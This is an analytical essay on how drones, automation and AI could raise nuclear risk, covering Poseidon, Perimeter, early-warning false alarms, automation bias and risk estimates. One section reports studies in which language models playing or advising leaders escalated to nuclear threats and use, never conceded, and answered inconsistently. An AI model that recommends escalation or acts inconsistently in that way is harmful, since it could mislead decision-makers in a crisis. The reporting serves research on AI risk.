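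Because nuclear and conventional forces are entangled, a widening war can also reach a nuclear threshold before it grows very large. In a war over Taiwan, for example, American drones might hunt missile trucks along the Chinese coast to protect American ships. Some of the trucks could be carrying the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. A drone's camera could not show which kind was on board, so the drones might destroy part of China's nuclear force without anyone ordering it.

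## What changes when the drone carries the nuclear weapon?

Drones with ordinary explosives can lead to the use of nuclear weapons only if a war escalates, but a drone carrying a nuclear warhead needs only an order, or a fault that has the same effect, to cause a nuclear explosion. The main example is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian underwater drone that Vladimir Putin announced in March 2018. Its nuclear warhead is meant for ports, coastal cities and warships.

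### How real is Poseidon?

Poseidon is reportedly about 24 metres long. Lemmer's *Poseidon* (2022) gives its diameter as 1.5 to 2 metres and its likely top speed as 70 knots (130 km/h). A conventional torpedo reaches about 50 knots, and an American attack submarine about 25. Poseidon can reportedly dive to 1,000 metres, deeper than most crewed submarines, and travel 10,000 km, although a reactor should let it go much farther. All these figures for Poseidon come from Russian sources or outside estimates.

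Estimates of the Poseidon warhead's yield range from two to 100 megatons, and Lemmer reports that most experts consider two the most realistic. A two-megaton explosion in a harbour could wreck a port city and spread fallout far downwind. An American government study from 1996, which Lemmer cites, found that only about 5% of the energy of an explosion in shallow water goes into waves. This casts doubt on a claim by Dmitry Kiselyov, a Russian television presenter, that a Poseidon exploding off Britain could cause a tsunami that would destroy the island.

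The submarines are the strongest evidence that the Poseidon programme is serious. Poseidon is much too big for an ordinary torpedo tube, so Russia has to build or convert submarines to carry it. The Khabarovsk, the first submarine designed to carry Poseidon, left its shipyard for trials in the White Sea on 17 August 2026. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) includes a photograph of it under way, but the news came from Russian military blogs and the shipyard had not announced the departure. Work on the Khabarovsk began in 2014, and it was due to enter service in 2020. It can reportedly carry six Poseidons and will join the Pacific Fleet. Russia began building a second submarine of the class in 2025 and plans a third.

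The Belgorod, an older submarine that Russia converted, has carried the Poseidon in tests. Lemmer expects it to hold six Poseidons, while The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) reports that it has four launch tubes.

On 29 October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon the day before, and that the drone had run on its own reactor for the first time. According to ClickOrlando's *Putin says Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone was tested successfully* (2025), he did not say where this happened or give other details. Even if his account is true, it shows at most that the reactor started and drove the vehicle for a while, because he gave no distance, speed or depth.

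The Insider goes further and notes that nobody has confirmed that a finished weapon exists. It adds that Russia cannot test the whole system without risking an environmental catastrophe, but nuclear powers don't test their missiles with live warheads either. A long full-speed run with a dummy warhead would be convincing enough, and Russia has not shown one. American intelligence expected Poseidon to enter service in 2027, and in May 2026 the Russian outlet News.ru's *«Непобедимое оружие»* described the work as almost complete. The Khabarovsk's six-year delay is a reason to doubt such dates.

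### What would the drone do by itself?

Lemmer asks whether Poseidon is a very large torpedo that goes straight to a preprogrammed city, or a vehicle that could roam the oceans for months until it receives an order to attack. If it is a torpedo, a person decides on a nuclear attack before the launch, and the software only has to find the way. If it is a roaming vehicle, that decision comes after the launch, so the attack depends on whether the order reaches the vehicle.

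| Task | What outsiders know about Poseidon |
|---|---|
| Navigating to a distant coast | Almost certainly automated, since nobody could steer it by radio deep underwater |
| Evading an enemy's defences | Some writers say AI would do this, without public evidence |
| Waiting at sea or on the seabed | Rumours of a seabed version |
| Receiving an order after launch | Unknown |
| Turning back when recalled | Unknown |
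| Choosing or confirming a target | No evidence that it can |

Sethi (2026) calls Poseidon "AI-enabled" and intelligent enough to elude ocean defences. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) are more careful in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. They found one Russian source suggesting that Poseidon might use AI to evade its pursuers, but they also cite H. I. Sutton, a submarine specialist, who expects its routes to be simple and fairly direct because simple software is reliable. Sutton's view is more plausible. If Poseidon really can travel at 70 knots and a depth of 1,000 metres, it has little need for clever manoeuvres.

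Sending an order to a nuclear-armed drone deep underwater would be difficult. Radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so a drone at 1,000 metres would have to rise, trail an aerial near the surface or listen for a loud sound signal. Rising or trailing an aerial would make the drone easier to find, and an enemy could also hear the sound signal.

If a person has programmed the target, Poseidon is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, even though it crosses an ocean unaided. But in 2018 Russia's defence ministry said that Poseidon could also attack aircraft carrier groups. Because a carrier moves, the drone would need updates from headquarters or would have to find the ship with its own sonar, and Lemmer writes that neither is easy without risking detection. If Poseidon relied on its sonar, software would be identifying the target of a nuclear weapon, and a mistake could mean a nuclear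 attack on a ship from a country not in the war.

### What could go wrong after launch

Before an armed drone leaves port, its designers have to decide whether it will come home, keep waiting or attack if it loses contact. One reason to program a retaliatory weapon to attack is that a successful strike on Moscow would also destroy the transmitters there. But most losses of contact would have other causes. Suppose that a fault breaks the link on one patrol in ten, and that the chance of a nuclear war destroying the transmitters is one in 1,000 per patrol. Faults would then cause about 99% of losses of contact, and a drone that attacked whenever it lost contact would nearly always be starting a nuclear war.

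The safer rule is that a drone that loses contact with its commanders does not use its weapon. But an enemy could then disable the drone by destroying the transmitters that send its orders, and a retaliatory weapon has to survive that kind of attack. The Soviet Union faced the same problem with its missiles, and its Perimeter system reportedly left the last decision to officers in a bunker, but a drone has nobody on board to make that decision.

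A waiting drone could also receive or detect a false signal to attack. Even if this were very unlikely for any one drone, the risk would build up with numbers and time. Russian media have reported a plan for 30 Poseidons. If 30 drones each waited at sea for 20 years, with one chance in 10,000 per drone per year of a false attack, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^600,

or about 6%. The yearly figure is invented, and coded orders and several separate locks could make the real one far smaller. Missiles in silos and submarines also wait for decades, but people can inspect them and disconnect a faulty part. Nobody could do that for a drone in mid-ocean.

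An enemy could also find a drone that had broken down. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth reconnaissance drone came down in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology. Modern warheads have locks, so whoever recovered a nuclear-armed drone probably couldn't set off the warhead, but they would gain nuclear material and design secrets. If it broke down, Poseidon would also leave a reactor on the seabed. Lemmer thinks the reactor probably has little shielding, which makes the drone a contamination risk even in peacetime.

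Having a crew on board does not prevent the loss of a nuclear weapon. In 1966 an American B-52 bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain, and one of its four hydrogen bombs lay on the seabed for 80 days. Two years later another B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland. The United States then stopped flying nuclear weapons on routine patrols because keeping armed aircraft in the air all year had proved too risky, a reason that applies equally to drones.

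A crew helps protect against hackers because someone on board can disconnect a system that is behaving strangely. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* describes a worst case, which it considers less likely, in which a third party takes over one country's armed drone and uses it to attack another. Removing the drone's radio would block one route for hackers, but malicious code could still get in through maintenance crews' software, and the owner could no longer call the drone back.

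The last danger exists even if the drone works properly. Suppose American sonar picked up a Poseidon in the western Atlantic. It might be on a test, on patrol or on its way to attack New York. The Americans might not even know whether it was nuclear, because Russian officials, according to Asia Times, describe Poseidon as a "multipurpose" weapon that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. If they destroyed it, Russia might conclude that the United States had begun to attack its nuclear forces. If they left it alone because they misjudged its mission, they could lose a city.

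Russia could exploit that fear. Newsit's *Το πυρηνικό υποβρύχιο Khabarovsk έβγαλε στη θάλασσα ο Πούτιν για να τρομοκρατήσει* (2026) quotes William Alberque, a former NATO official, who imagines Russia launching Poseidons at the start of a crisis and threatening to hit American submarine bases if the United States intervenes. The threat would work only if Russia could call the drones off. If they were going to explode regardless, the United States would have no reason to stay out. Being able to recall a nuclear-armed drone would make accidents less likely but would also make the drone more useful for blackmail.

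### How a missile and a bomber compare

Neither a ballistic missile nor a Poseidon can be recalled after launch, but the Poseidon's journey is much longer. A missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* calculates that a Poseidon at full speed would need about 57 hours to reach New York from the Barents Sea, 41 hours from the Denmark Strait (between Greenland and Iceland), and nearly 11 hours from Bermuda. It might travel more slowly to make less noise. At 25 knots, the trip from the Barents Sea would take almost a week.

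Governments are unlikely to negotiate a ceasefire in 40 minutes, but they might in two days. If Russia couldn't recall its Poseidons, they could destroy American ports after both sides had agreed to stop, and the United States might retaliate. Russia could warn the Americans and tell them where to look, but the Americans would then have to trust a country that had just attacked them and find a way to stop fast vehicles a kilometre underwater.

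A crewed bomber takes hours to arrive, and its crew can turn back at any point before releasing the weapon. During the Cold War, American bombers on alert flew to a set point and returned unless they received a coded order to continue. Software could follow the same rule, so an uncrewed bomber could also be recalled. A crew matters most when something happens that the rule does not cover, such as a garbled order or an instrument that is obviously wrong. Pilots make mistakes too, but their own lives are at stake and they can ask for an explanation.

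*A Stable Nuclear Future?* mainly distinguishes weapons that can be sent on patrol from those that only travel to a target. An uncrewed bomber on patrol would carry a nuclear weapon before anyone had decided to use it, controlled only by its software and radio link. If Poseidon is only a slow torpedo, it avoids that problem, but its long journey makes it harder to end a war.

### Does a safer deterrent make war less likely?

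The best argument for such a drone is that it would survive an attack, so the United States would gain less by striking first and Russia would have less reason to fire its missiles early. When Putin presented Poseidon in 2018, he said that American missile defences could eventually make Russia's existing nuclear weapons worthless. Poseidon would avoid those defences by travelling underwater.

The reasoning is sound, but Russia gains little from Poseidon because its deterrent is already secure. Its missiles on land and in submarines carry well over a thousand warheads, and six Poseidons would add less than 1%. James Mattis, then the American defence secretary, said in 2018 that the weapon would not change the strategic balance. It could not reach missile silos or command centres far inland, and it would arrive long after the main exchange of missiles. Michael Kofman, an analyst of the Russian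 military whom Lemmer quotes, wrote that improving existing weapons would have been "infinitely cheaper". Poseidon would be more useful if missile defences could stop most of the missiles Russia could fire after being attacked.

The drone's own security is also doubtful. A submarine carrying six of them would be a tempting target, especially in port. Keeping the drones on the seabed instead would solve that problem but leave nuclear weapons unattended.

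American planners may also see Poseidon as a first-strike weapon. Joshua Portzer, a US Navy officer whom Lemmer cites, has argued that Russia could use it in a surprise attack on a naval base such as Norfolk or San Diego. Satellites detect missile launches by their heat, but they could not detect an underwater drone this way. If a submarine released the drone close to the coast, the United States might have much less warning than the drone's top speed suggests. Poseidon could therefore make the United States more nervous, which would undo part of the benefit of reassuring Russia.

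The case for a nuclear-armed drone is stronger for a country whose other nuclear weapons might not survive an attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* predicts that states with insecure arsenals will accept more of the risks of automation, and says that an underwater weapon would be worth more against an enemy whose important targets lie on the coast. Both conditions apply to North Korea, which says it has tested its own nuclear underwater drone, the Haeil, though South Korea's military has questioned its claims. A poor country under threat has a strong reason to want such a weapon, but it also has less money for the tests and safeguards that would keep it under control.

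Nuclear-armed drones on constant patrol would be harder to destroy in a surprise attack than bombers on the ground, like the Russian ones hit on their runways in 2025. B-2 crews have flown for up to 40 hours at a time, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. But constant patrols would also mean that drones spend far more time in the air with nuclear weapons on board.

### Burevestnik and the B-21

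Russia is also developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Russia's top general said it flew 14,000 km in 15 hours on 21 October 2025 (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025, *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*). That is an average of about 930 km/h, roughly the speed of an airliner. Putin said at the time that the armed forces still had to work out how to use the missile and build the facilities for it. A prototype exploded in 2019 and killed five scientists.

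If Russia uses Burevestnik only to fly to a chosen target, the missile will work like other cruise missiles but with a much longer range. Its reactor could in principle also let it circle for days while waiting for an order. It would then have the same problems with lost links and false signals as a Poseidon on patrol, and a crash would scatter radioactive material even if the warhead did not explode.

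The United States is building a bomber, the B-21, that could one day fly without a crew. The U.S. Air Force's fact sheet, *B-21 Raider*, describes it as able to carry nuclear weapons and suited to "manned or unmanned operations". For now, the air force plans to use pilots. In January 2026 General Stephen Davis, who commands the American bomber force, called flight without a crew "a future capability" in The War Zone's *B-21 Raider Future Insights From Global Strike Command’s Top General*. On 9 July 2026 the air force decided that each B-21 would have two pilots, after considering one pilot and a weapons officer, according to Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot*.

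Neither statement rules out a nuclear mission without a crew. Senior officers have long disliked the idea, and in 2016 one of Davis's predecessors, General Robin Rand, said he wanted a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. A promise that a human will decide on any nuclear attack would still allow such a mission, since a president could give the order and an aircraft without a crew could carry it out. Proposals to ban nuclear-armed drones would also cover the aircraft.

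## How much do machines already shape the decision to launch?

Machines collect and sort most of the information a president would use to decide whether to order a nuclear attack. Even if a person always gives the order, software can influence the decision through what it reports, leaves out or recommends.

### From the sensor to the order

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early warning as semi-automated. Machines detect and track possible missile launches, and human operators judge whether the threat is real. The table shows the path of the information from there to the launch order.

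| Step | Who or what does it now | What AI could add | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars, mostly automatically | Fewer false tracks, quicker discovery of broken sensors | Software dismisses a real missile as clutter |
| Fusion (combining the data) | Computers and analysts | Links between reports that analysts would miss | One piece of evidence counts twice |
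| Assessment | Officers | Comparison with earlier launches | Software misses the political context |
| Recommendation | Officers and advisers | Faster comparison of options | The options lean towards escalation |
| Order | A leader, then the crews | Better defence against hackers | Nobody has time to stop a mistaken order |

Drones do little to help detect missiles in flight, because satellites and radars cover much larger areas. They could be more useful before a launch, for example by filming crews as they load bombers or drive missile trucks out of a base. Software would probably sort the footage first, because analysts could not watch it all.

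Warning systems also have to identify drones. Under Russia's 2024 doctrine, a massive drone attack across its border is a possible reason to use nuclear weapons. Software that sorts radar tracks into drones, decoys and cruise missiles could therefore influence a decision to use them. Even if the software correctly identifies a cruise missile, radar cannot show whether it has a nuclear warhead.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, plans to develop software that combines data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources. Combining sources helps most when they are independent. If an intelligence summary repeats a satellite report and the software counts the two as separate confirmations, a weak warning will look strong.

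### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite early-warning system showed one American missile heading for the Soviet Union, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He decided that the warning was a computer error and did not report an attack to the leadership. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

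*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says that a report of an attack could have led Soviet leaders to retaliate immediately. That was possible but not certain, since other people would also have had to believe the warning. The risk was higher that month because Soviet pilots had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September and relations with the United States were extremely tense.

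Petrov reached the right answer by using knowledge that was not in the satellite data. A programmer could now write a rule that a launch of five missiles is unlikely to be a first strike, but would have to think of the rule in advance, and an enemy that learned of it could exploit it. Software that learns from examples can be trained on thousands of test launches and false alarms, but not on a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one.

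### What Perimeter did and did not automate

The Soviet Union automated part of its retaliation with the Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked. Once someone had activated it, a network of sensors checked for the radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure that a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory would cause. If the sensors detected these signs, the system tested whether it still had a link to the country's leaders. If the link was down, the system was designed to treat the leaders as dead and give launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

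Perimeter therefore automated the conclusion that an attack had taken place and the transfer of authority, but the officer still had to decide whether to launch. Some form of the system may still be in use.

Petrov's false alarm could not have triggered Perimeter, because no nuclear weapon had exploded. The system may even have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who expects retaliation even if the government is destroyed has less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. The danger was that an accidental nuclear explosion might coincide with a broken communications link, leaving an officer with little information to decide whether a war had begun.

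The American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter an attack on Washington, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a later article by Schwartz and Horowitz. Advocates of such a system usually argue that new weapons could leave a president too little time to respond. But a system that had to react before any warhead landed would need to rely on warning sensors, so a false alarm like Petrov's could set it off.

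### Could AI make false alarms rarer?

AI could also prevent the kind of mistake that Petrov caught. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or check for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor. Checking for odd readings would have helped in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show large numbers of missiles that did not exist.

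A short calculation shows how much this could help. Let a be the chance of a real attack on a given day, d the chance that the system detects it, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. When an alarm sounds, the probability that it is real is

ad / (ad + (1 − a)f).

Suppose the chance of an attack is one in a million per day, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm about once every 1,000 days. An alarm then has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, there would be one about every 270 years instead of every three, but an alarm would still have only a 9% chance of being real.

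An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If the chance of an attack rises to one in 1,000 per day, an alarm from the old system has about a 50% chance of being real, and one from the improved system about 99%. Officers would have good reason to trust the improved system if it worked as well in a crisis as in peacetime. It might not, because jamming, damaged radars and large numbers of drones could produce signals that its designers had never tested it on.

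### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish two kinds of error. People may fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or they may act on an alert that is wrong. Petrov would have made the second kind of error if he had reported the five missiles as an attack.

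Accuracy can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a warning system gives ten false alarms a year and officers miss 1% of them, so one gets past them every ten years on average. If AI cuts the false alarms to one a year, but officers grow so used to trusting the system that they miss 20%, one will get past them every five years on average. These rates are invented, but they show why an engineer cannot judge the safety of a warning system from the software's accuracy alone.

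Kahn and colleagues also tested whether military training affects automation bias. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took part in a survey experiment. Each cadet identified a target in an imaginary military task, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in an earlier survey.

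This is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers answering a survey that typically took 12 minutes, and they risked nothing by being wrong. Their lessons on AI may explain the result, although the study cannot prove it. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 also had military training, but that training included being taught to trust the system.

People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A human check makes a warning system safer only if the person can tell when the machine is wrong.

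### Less time to find a mistake

A state that launches on warning has to catch a false alarm before the supposed missiles would arrive, whereas a state that waits for warheads to land will learn of the mistake when nothing explodes. Automation bias makes officers less likely to look for a mistake, and a short deadline makes it harder to find one.

Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, puts the traditional time for checking a warning and choosing a response at about 15 to 30 minutes. Suppose that officers need eight minutes on average to expose a false alarm, and that they are equally likely to succeed in any minute. The chance that they still believe it after t minutes is

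e^(−t/8).

After 20 minutes that chance is 8%, but after six minutes it is 47%. If AI halved the average time needed to find the mistake, the chance after six minutes would fall to 22%. Faster analysis can make up for some of the lost time, but it is much less useful if a commander responds by setting an earlier deadline.

Singer expects hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, to cut decision time to less than ten minutes. Singer attributes part of this reduction to AI in the gliders' guidance systems, but short warning times predate modern AI. Submarines close to an enemy's coast have been able to strike with similarly little warning since the Cold War.

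A slow drone that radar spots far away leaves a government hours to decide how to respond, while one launched from a truck outside a base, as in Spider's Web, gives almost no warning. If smuggled drones hit a warning radar, officers would have less data as well as less time.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can summarise intelligence and suggest what to do next. Researchers have tested how these models behave when they play or advise national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which one model played all eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. The model chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations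 (peace, after an invasion and after a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

All five models escalated, even from the peaceful start, and often suddenly. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. One of its explanations for a nuclear attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it." Of the four models with that training, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack, and such attacks made up at most 0.21% of the other two models' actions.

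The results depend heavily on how people set up the model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the peaceful scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B. Making its answers less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it, in fewer than 50 extra words, to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and ended its use of nuclear weapons. An officer could presumably make a model more aggressive just as easily, perhaps without meaning to, by describing a crisis in alarming terms.

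*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

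In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant against military targets in a region. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or surrender. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side backed down only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It was far more likely to escalate when a loss was about to become final, so testing it only in games without a deadline would have made it look much safer.

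The 95% figure is the share of games that included nuclear use, not the share of decisions. With about 31 decisions per game, a 9% chance of nuclear use at each decision would produce that figure if the decisions were independent. Payne's rules also rewarded aggression, because the side that escalated further gained territory and a large enough lead won the game.

Another rule represented accidents by replacing some moves with more aggressive ones. This happened 46 times, according to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. The accident rule caused two of those outcomes, and Gemini deliberately chose the third. A rule that can only raise the level of violence does make the models look more dangerous, as the critique argues, but it does not explain why they never made a concession.

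*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models as advisers rather than as players. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added alarming sentences to some versions. They asked each model every question five times, shuffling the possible answers, and collected about 380,000 responses.

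In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Every model recommended actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time. The average rate for threats and attacks together was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy, so Jensen and colleagues don't call it a bias.

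| Study | What the models did | What the figure counts | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Played eight countries for 14 turns | Share of actions | 0–0.21%, or about 7% without safety training |
| Payne | Played two rival leaders for up to 40 turns | Share of games with any tactical use | 95% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advised one country on one decision | Share of answers | Under 2% |

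The models in Jensen and colleagues' study also gave inconsistent answers. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time and five officers each ask it once, there is a 67% chance that at least one will receive that recommendation. The researchers used a setting that makes answers fairly random, and a command could choose a less random one. But a consistent model is not necessarily right. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

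### What these simulations can show about real commands

No nuclear power is known to have given a language model command of its weapons, so these experiments cannot show how likely a launch is. Panda and Reddie (2026) add in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the experiments provide data about language models, not human leaders. They suspect that the models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve, and much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

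The experiments can still reveal faults that would matter in an adviser. A model that changes its recommendation when someone repeats the question, or becomes far more aggressive near a deadline, is a poor guide in a nuclear crisis. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that strategists already use such models for advice (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

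Newer models have replaced most of those in the experiments, and may behave better or worse. More importantly, the studies leave out the human who would receive the advice. Jensen and colleagues want future research to test whether a model's tendencies change what people decide. They also want experts to answer the same questions, because without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether a rate of 8% or 23% is unusually aggressive.

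### Would an automated threat be more believable?

A government might automate nuclear launch to frighten an enemy. Threats against a nuclear-armed state are hard to make credible, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a machine could make the threat more credible, because it would act regardless of the consequences unless someone had programmed it to take them into account. A leader who activates the machine gives up some control on purpose, as a player might in the game of chicken.

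Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments to test whether automating nuclear launch makes a threat more credible, one with British members of parliament and two with representative samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. In some versions people controlled the Russian launch, and in others an automated system did. Automation made the threat somewhat more credible, or made participants more willing to back down, but Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

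The members of parliament are a valuable sample because politicians would have to respond to such a threat. But the scenario they read assumed that the automated system existed. A real government would have to prove that its system worked and that nobody could switch it off at the last moment. Showing an enemy how the system worked might also help the enemy hack it. Perimeter, the best-known system of this kind, did little to frighten anyone in a crisis because the Soviet Union kept it secret.

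Automating this threat would also be harder than automating retaliation. Perimeter was designed to detect nuclear explosions, which are difficult to mistake for anything else. A machine guarding an occupied Estonia would have to recognise a NATO intervention, perhaps from drone footage, and determine whether a supply convoy or a stray aircraft counted as one. Automation might make the threat more believable, but an innocent movement could trigger a launch.

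### Will AI start a nuclear war?

Peter W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, thinks that governments will not let AI make the decision to launch. He argues that political leaders do not give away the most important decision they could face, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to. AI systems are also vulnerable to an enemy who feeds them false data. Armed forces have little need for AI to choose nuclear targets, since they select most of them in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

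This is good evidence about what the Chinese armed forces openly ask companies to build, although a secret nuclear project might not appear in such a list. The American evidence is similar. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their 2024 article on AI in nuclear command. They found that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continued, for example on protecting nuclear command systems from hackers. The department was more interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work.

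AI has changed decisions most in conventional war. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American army unit, using a system called Maven that helps identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, according to Singer. Agahi warns against relying on assessments from such systems without checking the intelligence behind them, and points to the American strike on a school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people. It is not publicly known how much software contributed to that mistake.

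Singer's argument is stronger for the final launch order than for the steps before it. Petrov was a duty officer, not a political leader, and his judgment mattered because the leadership had not yet heard about the alarm. A president who would never obey a computer might still trust a general whose assessment came from one. Perimeter also counts against the claim that authoritarian leaders keep such decisions for themselves. Soviet leaders were willing to let a machine pass their authority to a junior officer because they feared that an American attack would kill them before they could order a launch.

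Singer does expect AI to make nuclear war more likely by making people more likely to start one. Besides leaving less time for decisions, it could intensify an arms race in which each side fears falling permanently behind. It could also lead governments to misjudge each other, because the quality of an enemy's military software is harder to measure than the number of its missiles. Forged images can also mislead them, and Singer notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated pictures online. A fake video of drones destroying a missile submarine could reach a leader long before the navy had checked whether the submarine was safe.

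## How much could drones add to the chance and the toll of nuclear war?

Nobody can measure the yearly chance of nuclear war. The only war in which anyone used nuclear weapons ended in 1945, when only one country had them. Researchers therefore have to rely on the long peace since then, near misses, models and expert opinion. Drones mostly increase an existing risk, so any estimate of what they add depends on the estimate of that risk.

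### The record, the near misses and the models

By the end of 2026 the world had gone 81 years without nuclear use in war, but that record doesn't rule out a substantial annual risk. If the chance of nuclear use were 3.6% every year, there would still be a 5% chance of going 81 years without it, and a 67% chance of nuclear use at least once in 30 years.

In some years the danger was far above average. Bunn's Harvard lecture *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026) gives two estimates from people with access to secret intelligence. John F. Kennedy guessed that the Cuban missile crisis had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. In 2022 American agencies estimated a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Nobody can check either figure, because the Cuban crisis happened only once and Ukraine's army stopped short of Crimea.

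A simple model turns such crises into a yearly figure. If grave crises happen c times a year, and each has a probability u of leading to nuclear use, the yearly chance is about

c × u.

Counting only Cuba and Ukraine gives two crises in 81 years. If u is Kennedy's one in three, the chance of nuclear use is 0.8% a year. Bunn also lists the 1961 Berlin crisis and the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, and including them doubles the estimate to 1.6%. With two crises and a u of one in ten, the estimate is 0.25%. The highest of these estimates is more than six times the lowest, although all three are based on the same history. More elaborate models split u into steps, such as a false alarm, a failure to catch it and an order to launch. That makes the reasoning easier to follow, but someone still has to guess the probability of each step.

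Even the low estimates are worrying over a long period, because a chance of one in 1,000 per year comes to nearly 10% over a century.

### What the experts expect

The largest survey of nuclear specialists comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of 401 members of the American public gave 10%.

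Participants disagreed far more than the medians suggest. A quarter of the experts gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more.

Earlier surveys covered different events over different periods, so the table converts each answer to a yearly chance. The 2022 figures come from a tournament with 169 participants, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

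| Who answered, and when | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 12 experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
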